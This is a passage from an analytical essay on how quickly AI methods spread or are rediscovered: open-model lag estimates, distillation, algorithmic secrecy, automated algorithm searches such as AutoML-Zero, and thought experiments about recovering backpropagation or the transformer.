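The four months run from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had the method earlier. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck dates an early version, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. DeepSeek and Moonshot took at least 14 months from then to reproduce the method. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it. If so, OpenAI's researchers overestimated how easy the idea was to find.

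Counting from the announcement to a rival's release could also make reproduction look too slow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1-preview announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a working method into a product. Two weeks seems possible for a company that already had a strong model and people who knew reinforcement learning, but the claim is not publicly documented.

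### How far behind are open models?

Most comparisons between AI companies measure how good their models are, because outsiders can test a model without knowing how its makers trained it. These comparisons are often between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score, with no allowance for statistical uncertainty.

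In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a similar comparison for hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

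The table also includes newer figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the test measured | Date of the comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Hacking, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
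| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Judging photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

These lags may be underestimates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, and Epoch AI can only compare models with enough public results.

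### Why a lag is not a rediscovery time

A company can catch up with a rival's model without rediscovering its methods by training its own model on the better model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models from Alibaba. One with 32 billion weights then scored 73 per cent on AIME, close to R1's 80 per cent, although it had learned from R1's answers rather than through the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

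Rivals can also use a closed model's ordinary service to collect its outputs and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. Buck argues that because open models have probably relied heavily on distillation, their developers are further behind in algorithms than the gap in capability between open and closed models suggests.

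But distillation has limits. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 29 per cent on AIME. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well on many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A rival that wants a model with this range would still need a version of the method.

The rival may also get the method from people. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and Buck says he often hears about one AI company from friends at another. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Participants in the report's workshop thought someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer in a conversation at a party. It would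 be much harder to give away a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code this way.

Part of the lag also comes from a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models) combined. Even a rival that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. If training took three months, as in Epoch AI's example, it would account for all but one month of a four-month lag. A company could therefore know every relevant algorithm and still trail by several months. A shortage of chips thus makes a rival look less knowledgeable than it is. Distillation has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

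### Methods that took longer

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its success in a 2020 prediction contest showed that the problem was much easier to solve than most people had thought. Academics built their own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, though they could not simply copy AlphaFold 2's answers. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and knew some of the main features of its design, but not the full architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

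The academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how well the predicted shapes fit the real ones, against about 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation, which may explain part of the difference. DeepMind published its method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, in July 2021, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the gap.

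Open developers took longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, had comparable ability on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design and training secret, but it had also spent an enormous amount on computing, so the delay may be due more to the cost of training large models than to the difficulty of finding OpenAI's methods.

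In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Whether open models will repeat those jumps is unresolved, and AISI warned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, especially at the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

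According to Epoch AI's October figure, GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, was still at best about level with closed models from March or April. Six months is too short to conclude that rivals cannot reproduce the April jumps. The jumps also may not have come from a secret algorithm, since the companies could have used larger models, better data or more training. Outsiders don't know what produced the jumps, so they cannot tell what rivals lack.

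### How long do algorithmic secrets last?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations give their owners an advantage for only weeks, while others could do so for years. This range is their judgement of what is possible, since they did not measure how long a sample of secrets lasted. How long an advantage lasts depends partly on how much the product reveals. Users can see that a reasoning model takes time to think, but a small improvement in training may not be visible to them.

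Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is currently as informative as knowing what a well-connected outsider will know in 2.5 months. Company employees he asked gave similar estimates. That suggests most secrets are short-lived, but his guess covers safety research and unreleased models as well as algorithms. An employee also wouldn't know every secret at their own company, or most secrets at its competitors.

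One of Buck's examples shows how secrecy can hide multiple discoveries. In 2022, Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers can use to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. Buck says people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws. They may have worked the laws out independently or heard about them from one another, but a historian who counted only published papers would see one discovery.

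A secret can also be the knowledge that something does not work. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that training models on longer, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce huge gains. Rivals without that result could have spent months repeating the experiment. If a company never published its failures, outsiders would see no sign of the time it saved by knowing about them.

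It is hard to tell whether companies now publish less. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported that leading laboratories increasingly keep their most capable systems private, citing an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad but would not be released for months. Epoch AI reports that Meta and Alibaba have moved towards closed models. However, DeepSeek put R1's method through peer review, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it opened a model of its own. These examples are mostly about releasing models, but a company can release a model while keeping its training data secret, or publish a method while keeping the model private. Only the companies could settle the question, by counting the methods they use but do not publish.

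## Can computers rediscover machine-learning methods?

A computer search is a much cleaner test of rediscovery than a human case, because its designers can list everything it starts with. Nobody can say exactly what DeepSeek's researchers had learned about o1, or whether Rumelhart had heard a rumour about Werbos's idea. Designers can also repeat a search with one thing changed, and count the failures as well as the successes. But people still have to design the search, and they usually know the method they hope it will find.

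In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer assemble whole machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. One of the results was a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation.

### How AutoML-Zero works

Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and puts starting values in memory. Predict takes an example, such as a small image, and produces an answer. Learn then receives the right answer and can change what is in memory. The computer alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then scores the program by running Predict alone on new examples.

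Each line of a program applies one operation to single numbers, lists of numbers or matrices (grids of numbers). Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and matrix multiplication. They left out derivatives, so the search had to build any gradient calculation from these operations.

The search starts with a population of empty or random programs, usually between 100 and 1,000 of them, and repeats four steps.

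1. It removes the oldest program.
2. It picks ten programs at random and finds the one with the best score.
3. It copies that program.
4. It usually changes the copy at random, by adding or removing a line, rewriting a whole function or altering one detail of a line, then puts it in the population.

Programs that work are extremely rare. The easiest task was to fit data in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. Only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written method, even when the team allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length. On slightly harder tasks, the rate was as low as one in a trillion. A processor that checks 10,000 random programs a second would take about 17 minutes, on average, to find a successful one at the first rate and about three years at the second. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as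 random search on the easiest task. Random search found no successful programs for data that no weighted sum could fit.

### Did it find backpropagation?

To test whether the search could rediscover backpropagation, the team generated data with "teacher" networks, which were two-layer networks with random weights. The search had to find a program that gave the same answers as the teacher. With only one teacher, it wrote the teacher's weights into the program. When the team used up to a hundred teachers, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them, and the search produced a program that learned its weights.

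The program's Learn function computes the error, multiplies it by the second layer's weights to get each hidden unit's share, and uses the result to adjust the first layer. It also uses the step function, which had hindered researchers in the 1960s. Here, however, the step function gives the slope of a ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

One line of the program is only approximately right. The correction to a second-layer weight should be proportional to the hidden unit's output, but the program treats every active unit as if its output were 1. If the output is 3, the weight gets a third of the correction it should. But the error that reaches the first layer is exact, so it seems fair to call this backpropagation.

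It is much less clear how much help the search needed to find it. Real and colleagues ran a second search with far fewer hints, and the table compares the two searches.

| | Search with teacher networks | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match two-layer networks | Tell two kinds of small image apart |
| Operations allowed in Setup, Predict and Learn | 3, 3 and 8 | 7, 58 and 58 |
| Lines in each function | Exactly 21, 3 and 9 | Up to 21, 21 and 45 |
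| Processors | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Result | Two-layer network with backpropagation | One trained matrix with gradient descent |

In the search with teachers, Predict had exactly three lines and could use only the three operations that a two-layer network needs. This allowed 27 ways to fill the lines with operations, compared with 195,112 if there had been 58 operations. The search also had to choose where each line read and wrote its numbers. Real and colleagues had made the space much smaller for the search that found backpropagation, although their abstract says that evolution can find it "despite the vastness of this space". They acknowledge later in the paper that the teachers and the choice of operations favoured known algorithms.

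The open search was a fairer test. Runs generally lasted five days on 10,000 processors, equivalent to 137 years on one. At the speeds the team reports, a run of that length would test between 9 and 43 trillion programs. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a simple linear method. It used gradient descent, scaled each gradient to a standard length, added noise to its inputs and combined the weights from all its training steps. People had already invented all of these techniques. The program trained only one matrix of weights and had no hidden layer, so it did not use backpropagation. The open search therefore rediscovered gradient descent, but the evidence for rediscovering backpropagation comes from a single run that had a lot of help.

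Even the open search started with useful hints from its designers. They had already decided that a program should predict, see the right answer and then learn from it, and they provided matrices of a convenient size.

The same choices ruled out some methods. The programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, so they could not represent convolutions or several other standard techniques. The search would have had to find each layer of a deep network separately. Running more copies of AutoML-Zero would not have helped it find a method that its programs could not express, and in this it resembles the correlated search of the 1960s.

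### What repeated runs can measure

Unlike history, a computer search can be repeated many times. In one set of experiments, Real and colleagues started with a working two-layer network and searched for improvements. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs produced learning-rate decay, which means taking smaller steps as training goes on. When there was more time to train, only 3 of 30 did. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, and with 800 examples none did. The searches were equally able to find these methods in both conditions, but were much more likely to do so when the methods were useful.

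The team also varied the number of processors in searches that used the operations a neural network needs. A run succeeded if it produced a program more accurate than a plain neural network. None of the 100 runs with 10 processors succeeded, compared with 10 per cent of runs with 100 processors and 53 per cent of the 30 runs with 1,000 processors.

This is close to what the earlier toy calculation predicts for independent searchers. If a group of 100 processors has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten such groups succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, which is within the 18-point margin of error of the measured 53 per cent. However, the processors were not independent, because they regularly exchanged programs. Better search methods also mattered at least as much as the number of processors. Without four improvements that the team had made to the basic search,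 1,000 processors succeeded in none of 30 runs.

### From learned rules to AlphaEvolve

Other researchers have searched for new rules for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that DeepSeek used for R1. Many human-designed rules use a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. They often improve it by bootstrapping, or correcting an earlier estimate with a later one. If a game-playing program expects 10 more points, then earns 1 and expects 12 more, bootstrapping moves the first estimate from 10 towards 13.

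*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to learn a reinforcement-learning rule. The network developed its own alternative to value functions, along with a form of bootstrapping. Although trained only on toy problems, the rule also worked reasonably well on Atari video games. A successor called DiscoRL appeared in *Nature* in 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games.

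DiscoRL also depends on its designers, who chose the games it learned from. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt to replace those games with sixteen randomly generated environments, but it is still unclear whether this can produce a competitive rule. We can't learn from these searches whether computers would rediscover backpropagation, because the searches use it to train the rule.

A learned rule may also do the same job as a known rule in a different way, which makes it hard to say whether a search has rediscovered anything. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained neural networks to predict the motion of simple physical systems. For a weight on a spring, one network's law of motion had 42 significant terms, while the textbook law has one. Networks that started from different random weights tended to learn similar theories. This resembles multiple discovery,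 though some of the agreement may arise because all the networks were limited to the same 172 terms.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, changes programs less randomly because language models propose the edits. An automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps working on the better ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution for most of them and improved on it for several.

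The improvements are better evidence of discovery than the matches, although there were fewer of them. A match could be partly memory, because the language model may have read the best known solution or a description of how someone found it. That can't explain a better solution that nobody had published. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, a question in geometry, among the improvements. Even these could be small changes to something in the training data.

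AlphaEvolve also has help from people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that users supply a problem description and a simple first program, and that experts spent months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Its results seem repeatable, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. However, the open system's developers knew that those results were possible, and its language models may have been trained on text describing them.

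Searches for new architectures have similar problems. Real and colleagues point out that earlier searches usually combined layers that experts had already designed, and that random search was often nearly as good as more sophisticated methods because the designers had filled the search space with good solutions. A language-model agent can propose a wider range of designs, but its training data describes the transformer, so it can't rediscover that architecture in any useful sense.

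### Does hiding the names help?

Researchers might try to make a model's test fairer by disguising the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment with three episodes from the history of science and two constructed ones. In each, a language model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials when the quantities had their real names, but in only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced those names with meaningless ones.

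The model may have recognised the episodes, but that may not fully explain the drop in its score. Its score also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, on the constructed cases, which it presumably hadn't read about. Meaningful names may also make a problem easier to understand.

The disguise failed for Einstein's relativity, where the model was right every time. The researchers attributed this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is easy to recognise whatever the variables are called. Backpropagation would be hard to disguise for the same reason, since a model trained on many derivations of it would probably recognise an error multiplied by weights and slopes.

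### Models that have read only old text

It is safer to train a model that has never read about the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is living in 1910 does not reliably remove later knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that only training from scratch on text from the period guarantees a model free of later ideas. These models are weaker because there is much less old text to train on.

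In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest language models trained only on old text. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can come up with later inventions. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

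They have not run that test, but they have tried a much easier one. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from decades later, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of short exercises. The models solved some of them, but only with single-line programs or small changes to an example, which is far short of inventing an algorithm. For example, one model was given a function that shifted each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the inverse function by changing a plus to a minus.

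A more direct attempt at rediscovery comes from physics. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on text written before 1900, with extra training on physics. Its developer planned a final stage of reinforcement learning for discovery. The card covers a version from before that stage, so it documents preparation for the test rather than a successful rediscovery.

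Even these models show some influence from later periods. According to the card, the standard version of GPT-1900 learned from some later text. Talkie can produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, although its text is supposed to end in 1930. Such facts can come from misdated books or from introductions and footnotes that editors added later. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to help teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they admit that this influenced its behaviour.

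Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts, and the example answers they used to teach the model to follow instructions contained almost no words that were not in a source from before 1913. The model, which has 7 billion weights, scored 43 per cent on a set of easy school science questions. Talkie scored 56 per cent, and a modern model with only 4 billion weights scored 77 per cent.

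In principle, talkie could be a good model for testing whether a computer can rediscover backpropagation, because the books it was trained on cover the chain rule and should contain nothing about training neural networks. But talkie can barely write one line of code, so it would almost certainly fail, and its failure would tell us very little about how hard backpropagation is to find.

### Removing one idea from a modern model

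Another approach is to make a capable modern model forget a single result. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing the result along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, intermediate steps and equivalent results. The model would then have to derive the result again from only basic axioms and tools, and a computer could check the answer. One of Yang's examples is a fast method for finding a word in a text, which could be tested for correctness and speed.

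Yang's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. The biggest practical difficulty is that current unlearning methods may hide knowledge without removing it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found that it hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers. Most of the differences were in the last layers, which determine the output words, so the knowledge itself seemed largely intact. Yang also cites work in which a little extra training or prompting brought "forgotten" material back. A model that produced the supposedly forgotten result might therefore only be reproducing what it learned in training.

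It would also be hard to decide how much to remove. For backpropagation, the removed material would have to include equivalents from other fields, such as the adjoint method. But removing the chain rule too would take away mathematics that a real researcher would have. Yang suggests checking that the model still does well on unrelated tests. This would catch general damage but might miss damage to the specific area of mathematics the model needed.

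### What would a decisive test look like?

The transformer may be a better subject than backpropagation, because it is recent enough for a model to learn from a lot of text and code written before it. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a training cut-off in each year from 2000 to 2024, mostly built for financial research. The largest model has 4 billion weights, which is probably too few to rediscover the transformer, but it shows that training a model on text up to the end of 2016 is feasible.

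Researchers would then ask this model for a better way to process sequences such as sentences. They could give it a computing budget and let it run experiments, but they should not mention attention or suggest doing without recurrent networks. They would have to give it software from 2016, since current libraries include a ready-made transformer. They should set the standard of success in advance, such as matching the transformer's 28 points on the English-to-German test without a recurrent network and with no more computation than Google used. A design that met this standard would count even if it looked different from the transformer.

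They would need to check for leaks by asking the model about events and papers from after 2016, and avoid using newer models to train or judge it. They should also give the same task to a second model of the same size, trained on text up to 2018. If that model failed even after reading about the transformer, the task would be too hard for a model of that size, and the first model's failure would mean little. They could also tell the first model in half of the runs that a much better design exists, to measure how much knowing this helps.

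A single success could be luck or an undetected leak, so the test needs many runs. If 30 runs all failed, the chance of success per run would probably be below 10 per cent, since a 10 per cent chance would produce 30 failures in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Several successes, with records of the designs the model tried and rejected, would be strong evidence that someone could have invented the transformer from what was known in 2016.

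That result would still cover only one famous idea, most of whose parts were already in print. To estimate a typical rediscovery rate, researchers would have to repeat the test on a random sample of later papers, including ones that hardly anyone has read.

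## How fast would a forgotten AI method return today?

Suppose a method disappears from every paper, program and memory, along with every AI model trained on text about it, and anyone is free to look for it. People looking for it today would have large advantages over Rosenblatt and Widrow in the 1960s. These would help more with some methods than others, because a mathematician can derive some on paper, while others show their value only in expensive experiments.

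### What has changed since the 1960s

In 1960 only a few control engineers knew how to carry sensitivities backwards through a calculation. Today weather forecasters use this technique, called the adjoint method, to correct a forecast's starting conditions, and aircraft designers use it to find which changes to a wing would reduce drag. Programmers in many other sciences compute gradients with automatic differentiation software. If one field lost the technique, people in several others could supply it.

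Small experiments now take very little time or money. A laptop can repeat an early demonstration of backpropagation in a fraction of a second, so a student could try thousands of variations in an afternoon, including ones an expert would dismiss.

Many more people are also looking for AI methods today than in the 1960s. Three American groups tried to train hidden layers in that decade, whereas the one conference Huang studied received about 4,000 papers a year.

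The most important change may be that people would know the method can work. Widrow could not tell whether he had missed the right training rule or none existed. People who remembered chatbots would know that such a rule existed, so they would sooner question an assumption such as the step function. Knowing that something is possible attracts people to the search and makes them less likely to share a mistake for long.

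### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example, Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer, was also forgotten. Babbage had trouble making parts precise enough to build it. Hooker writes that no continuous path connects his ideas with modern computing, and that others rediscovered several of them a century later, when they had the electronics to show that the ideas worked.

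Ordinary processors are slow at multiplying the large matrices used in neural networks, because they handle instructions more or less one at a time and fetch data through a single channel. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s many AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which suit logic but are awkward for neural networks.

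Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the three-decade delay before most researchers took deep networks seriously. Hardware explains the years after 1986 better than the years before, since the early demonstrations of backpropagation could have run on much older computers.

Anyone looking for a lost neural-network method today would benefit from the hardware lottery. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes chips that specialise in matrix calculations and increasingly in attention. But the same chips make other ideas look bad. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. She estimates that a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, and few companies would commit that much to an untested idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025)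 suggests that text diffusion, which produces text by gradually removing noise, could be a loser in today's lottery.

Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done well on chips designed for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) rightly notes that the hardware lottery does not prove the losing designs were better. It also describes how a design that trains efficiently can extend its lead by attracting more tests, better tools and more money until its success looks inevitable. Present hardware therefore speeds the rediscovery of methods that suit it and slows the rediscovery of others. Backpropagation and the transformer suit it very well, so estimates of how fast they would return are probably too optimistic for a lost method chosen at random.

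### Ideas that need large experiments

The gradient rule derived for a small network holds for a network of any size, but nobody can derive in the same way how well a design will perform with a thousand times more computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how to divide computation between a larger model and more training data, and recommended putting relatively little of any increase into data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments. The two recipes perform about equally well at that size, and the 2022 recipe does better only in larger models, so anyone who lost it would need large experiments to recover it.

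Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much the value of a method depends on scale. They used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of operations an old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the number a new method needs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language researchers used before 2017, in models of up to 29 million weights. A modern transformer had a gain of about 8 at a low level of performance and 29 at a higher level that took more computation to reach.

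Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla recipe adds another factor of 3.7. Smaller refinements bring the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88 per cent of that total. Most of the refinements they tested had gains below 2, so a company that forgot one of them could make up for it with less than twice the computation, and might never notice the loss.

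The large numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments all used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of 8 at 10¹⁶ operations doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. It would then be 512 at 10²² operations. With a growth factor of 1.7 instead of 2, it would be 193, and with 2.3 it would be 1,184. Epoch AI quotes a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations, apparently from an earlier version of the study. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning to scale transformers well and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in effort.

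Better data may also explain some of the progress credited to algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs gave 3.7. All the designs they compared were transformers, so this result is consistent with the large gain from the transformer itself. But a company could lose more by forgetting how to filter its training text than by forgetting several years of design improvements. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for larger models.

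In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large models, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They classify the transformer as compute-dependent and estimate from published translation results that it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50. They also tested smaller changes in models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the others, roughly doubled the computation needed in the smaller model, a gain of 0.52. Its gain was 0.96 in the larger model, where it needed only slightly more computation, but a researcher who had only the smaller model would have dropped it.

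Their experiment is weak evidence for the general claim. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gain from layer normalisation, which they call compute-independent, fell from 1.84 to 1.42. The gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also hard to reconcile with their other results, because sparse attention finished with a lower error than the unmodified model, which by their definition should give a gain of at least 1.

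Finding a method can take little computation even if the method helps more at larger scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation it took to develop 36 methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half could also have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The estimates leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method still helps in large models.

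The transformer fits both findings. Its inventors could discover it with little computation because it immediately beat other translation systems, but they could not tell from their experiments how well it would perform with a thousand times more computation. A method that does worse than its rivals in small models would be much harder to rediscover, since someone with a very large computer would need a reason to persist with it.

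### Erasing backpropagation

Suppose backpropagation vanishes along with all automatic differentiation software. Control engineers still have the adjoint method, and one of their formulas is a very large clue:

gₜ = gₜ₊₁ · ∂xₜ₊₁/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the state of a system at step t, and gₜ is the sensitivity of the final result to that state. If t counts layers instead of moments in time, this is the backward pass for a plain layered network. Researchers could also learn from old image-recognition programs, even without the training code, that working networks use ReLUs or other units with a useful slope, not the step function of the 1960s.

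If backpropagation were forgotten, every company that trains neural networks would need it. They could still estimate a gradient by changing one weight at a time, and people trying to speed this up would soon notice that they were repeating many calculations. To test a proposed shortcut on a network with 1,000 weights, they would compute the gradient the slow way, with 1,001 runs, and check that the shortcut gave the same result. A laptop could do this in a moment, and a proof from the chain rule would show that the shortcut works for networks of any size.

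We can roughly estimate the wait from the historical rate of rediscovery. On the loose count, people rediscovered the backward pass about once every three years, or 0.32 times a year, and few of them were looking for a way to train networks. If ten times as many suitable people were looking today, which is a guess and probably a low one, they would make 3.2 discoveries a year. The average wait would be about four months, and the chance of at least one discovery within a year would be 96 per cent.

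A reasonable estimate for the method's return is a few weeks to two years, assuming people remember that large networks worked. If they had forgotten that too, engineers would still have the adjoint method but little reason to apply it to networks. That step took about two decades the first time. With cheap computers and many more researchers, two to ten years seems more likely now. Both estimates would be longer if every equivalent method in other fields had also been forgotten.

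### Erasing the transformer

If the transformer, introduced in 2017, and everything built on it vanished but earlier research survived, researchers would still have most of its parts, including attention, residual connections and layer normalisation.

Researchers could also arrive at the transformer through graph neural networks. A graph neural network updates each item in a network, such as an atom in a molecule, using information from its neighbours. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a transformer does the same with words, treating every word in a sentence as a neighbour of every other. Graph networks usually train far more slowly on current chips because their scattered connections do not fit neatly into large matrices. Someone who connected every word to every other would have a regular matrix calculation and might be surprised by how fast it ran.

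An engineer who had never heard of transformers might get a hint from the design of AI chips by asking why machines for multiplying matrices need to compute so many exponentials. Standard attention applies an exponential to each score, and this became a bottleneck as chips got faster at multiplying matrices. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), Nvidia doubled the speed of the circuits that compute exponentials between its Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips. Nvidia also reports that its Rubin chips compute exponentials two to four times as fast, depending on the number format.

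Chatbot companies would search hardest for the forgotten method. If the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is even roughly right, replacing transformers with LSTMs would require hundreds of times more computation, and no company could simply buy that much.

The deciding experiment would be to train the new design and an LSTM on the same text with the same amount of computation. Barnett estimates that training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s can do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they could repeat that training in 83 minutes at full speed, though several hours is more realistic. A much smaller test might be enough. Gundlach and colleagues measured the eightfold gain at about 10¹⁵ operations, which one H100 can do in about a second at full speed, although their transformer included later refinements.

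The transformer came less than three years after attention was introduced for translation, and Facebook's team nearly reached the same design at the same time. If the transformer were forgotten today, six months to three years would be a reasonable estimate for its return, because there are more researchers now and they would know what they were trying to build. If chatbots were forgotten too, it might take one to five years, since translation would still be a good reason to look for the design. It could then take several more years to discover that the design could also run a chatbot, because someone would have to pay for much larger models without knowing what they would do. All of this would take longer if attention had also been forgotten.

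### Erasing reinforcement learning on checkable answers

If everyone forgot that rewarding a chatbot for correct answers can teach it to reason, they would still have strong chatbots, methods for training them on human ratings, and programs that learned games through rewards. They would also have large collections of mathematics problems with answers and programming tasks with tests. To rediscover the method, someone would only need to combine these.

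Companies that sell help with mathematics and programming would want the result. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times the computation in the first stage of training, although reasoning models cost more to run.

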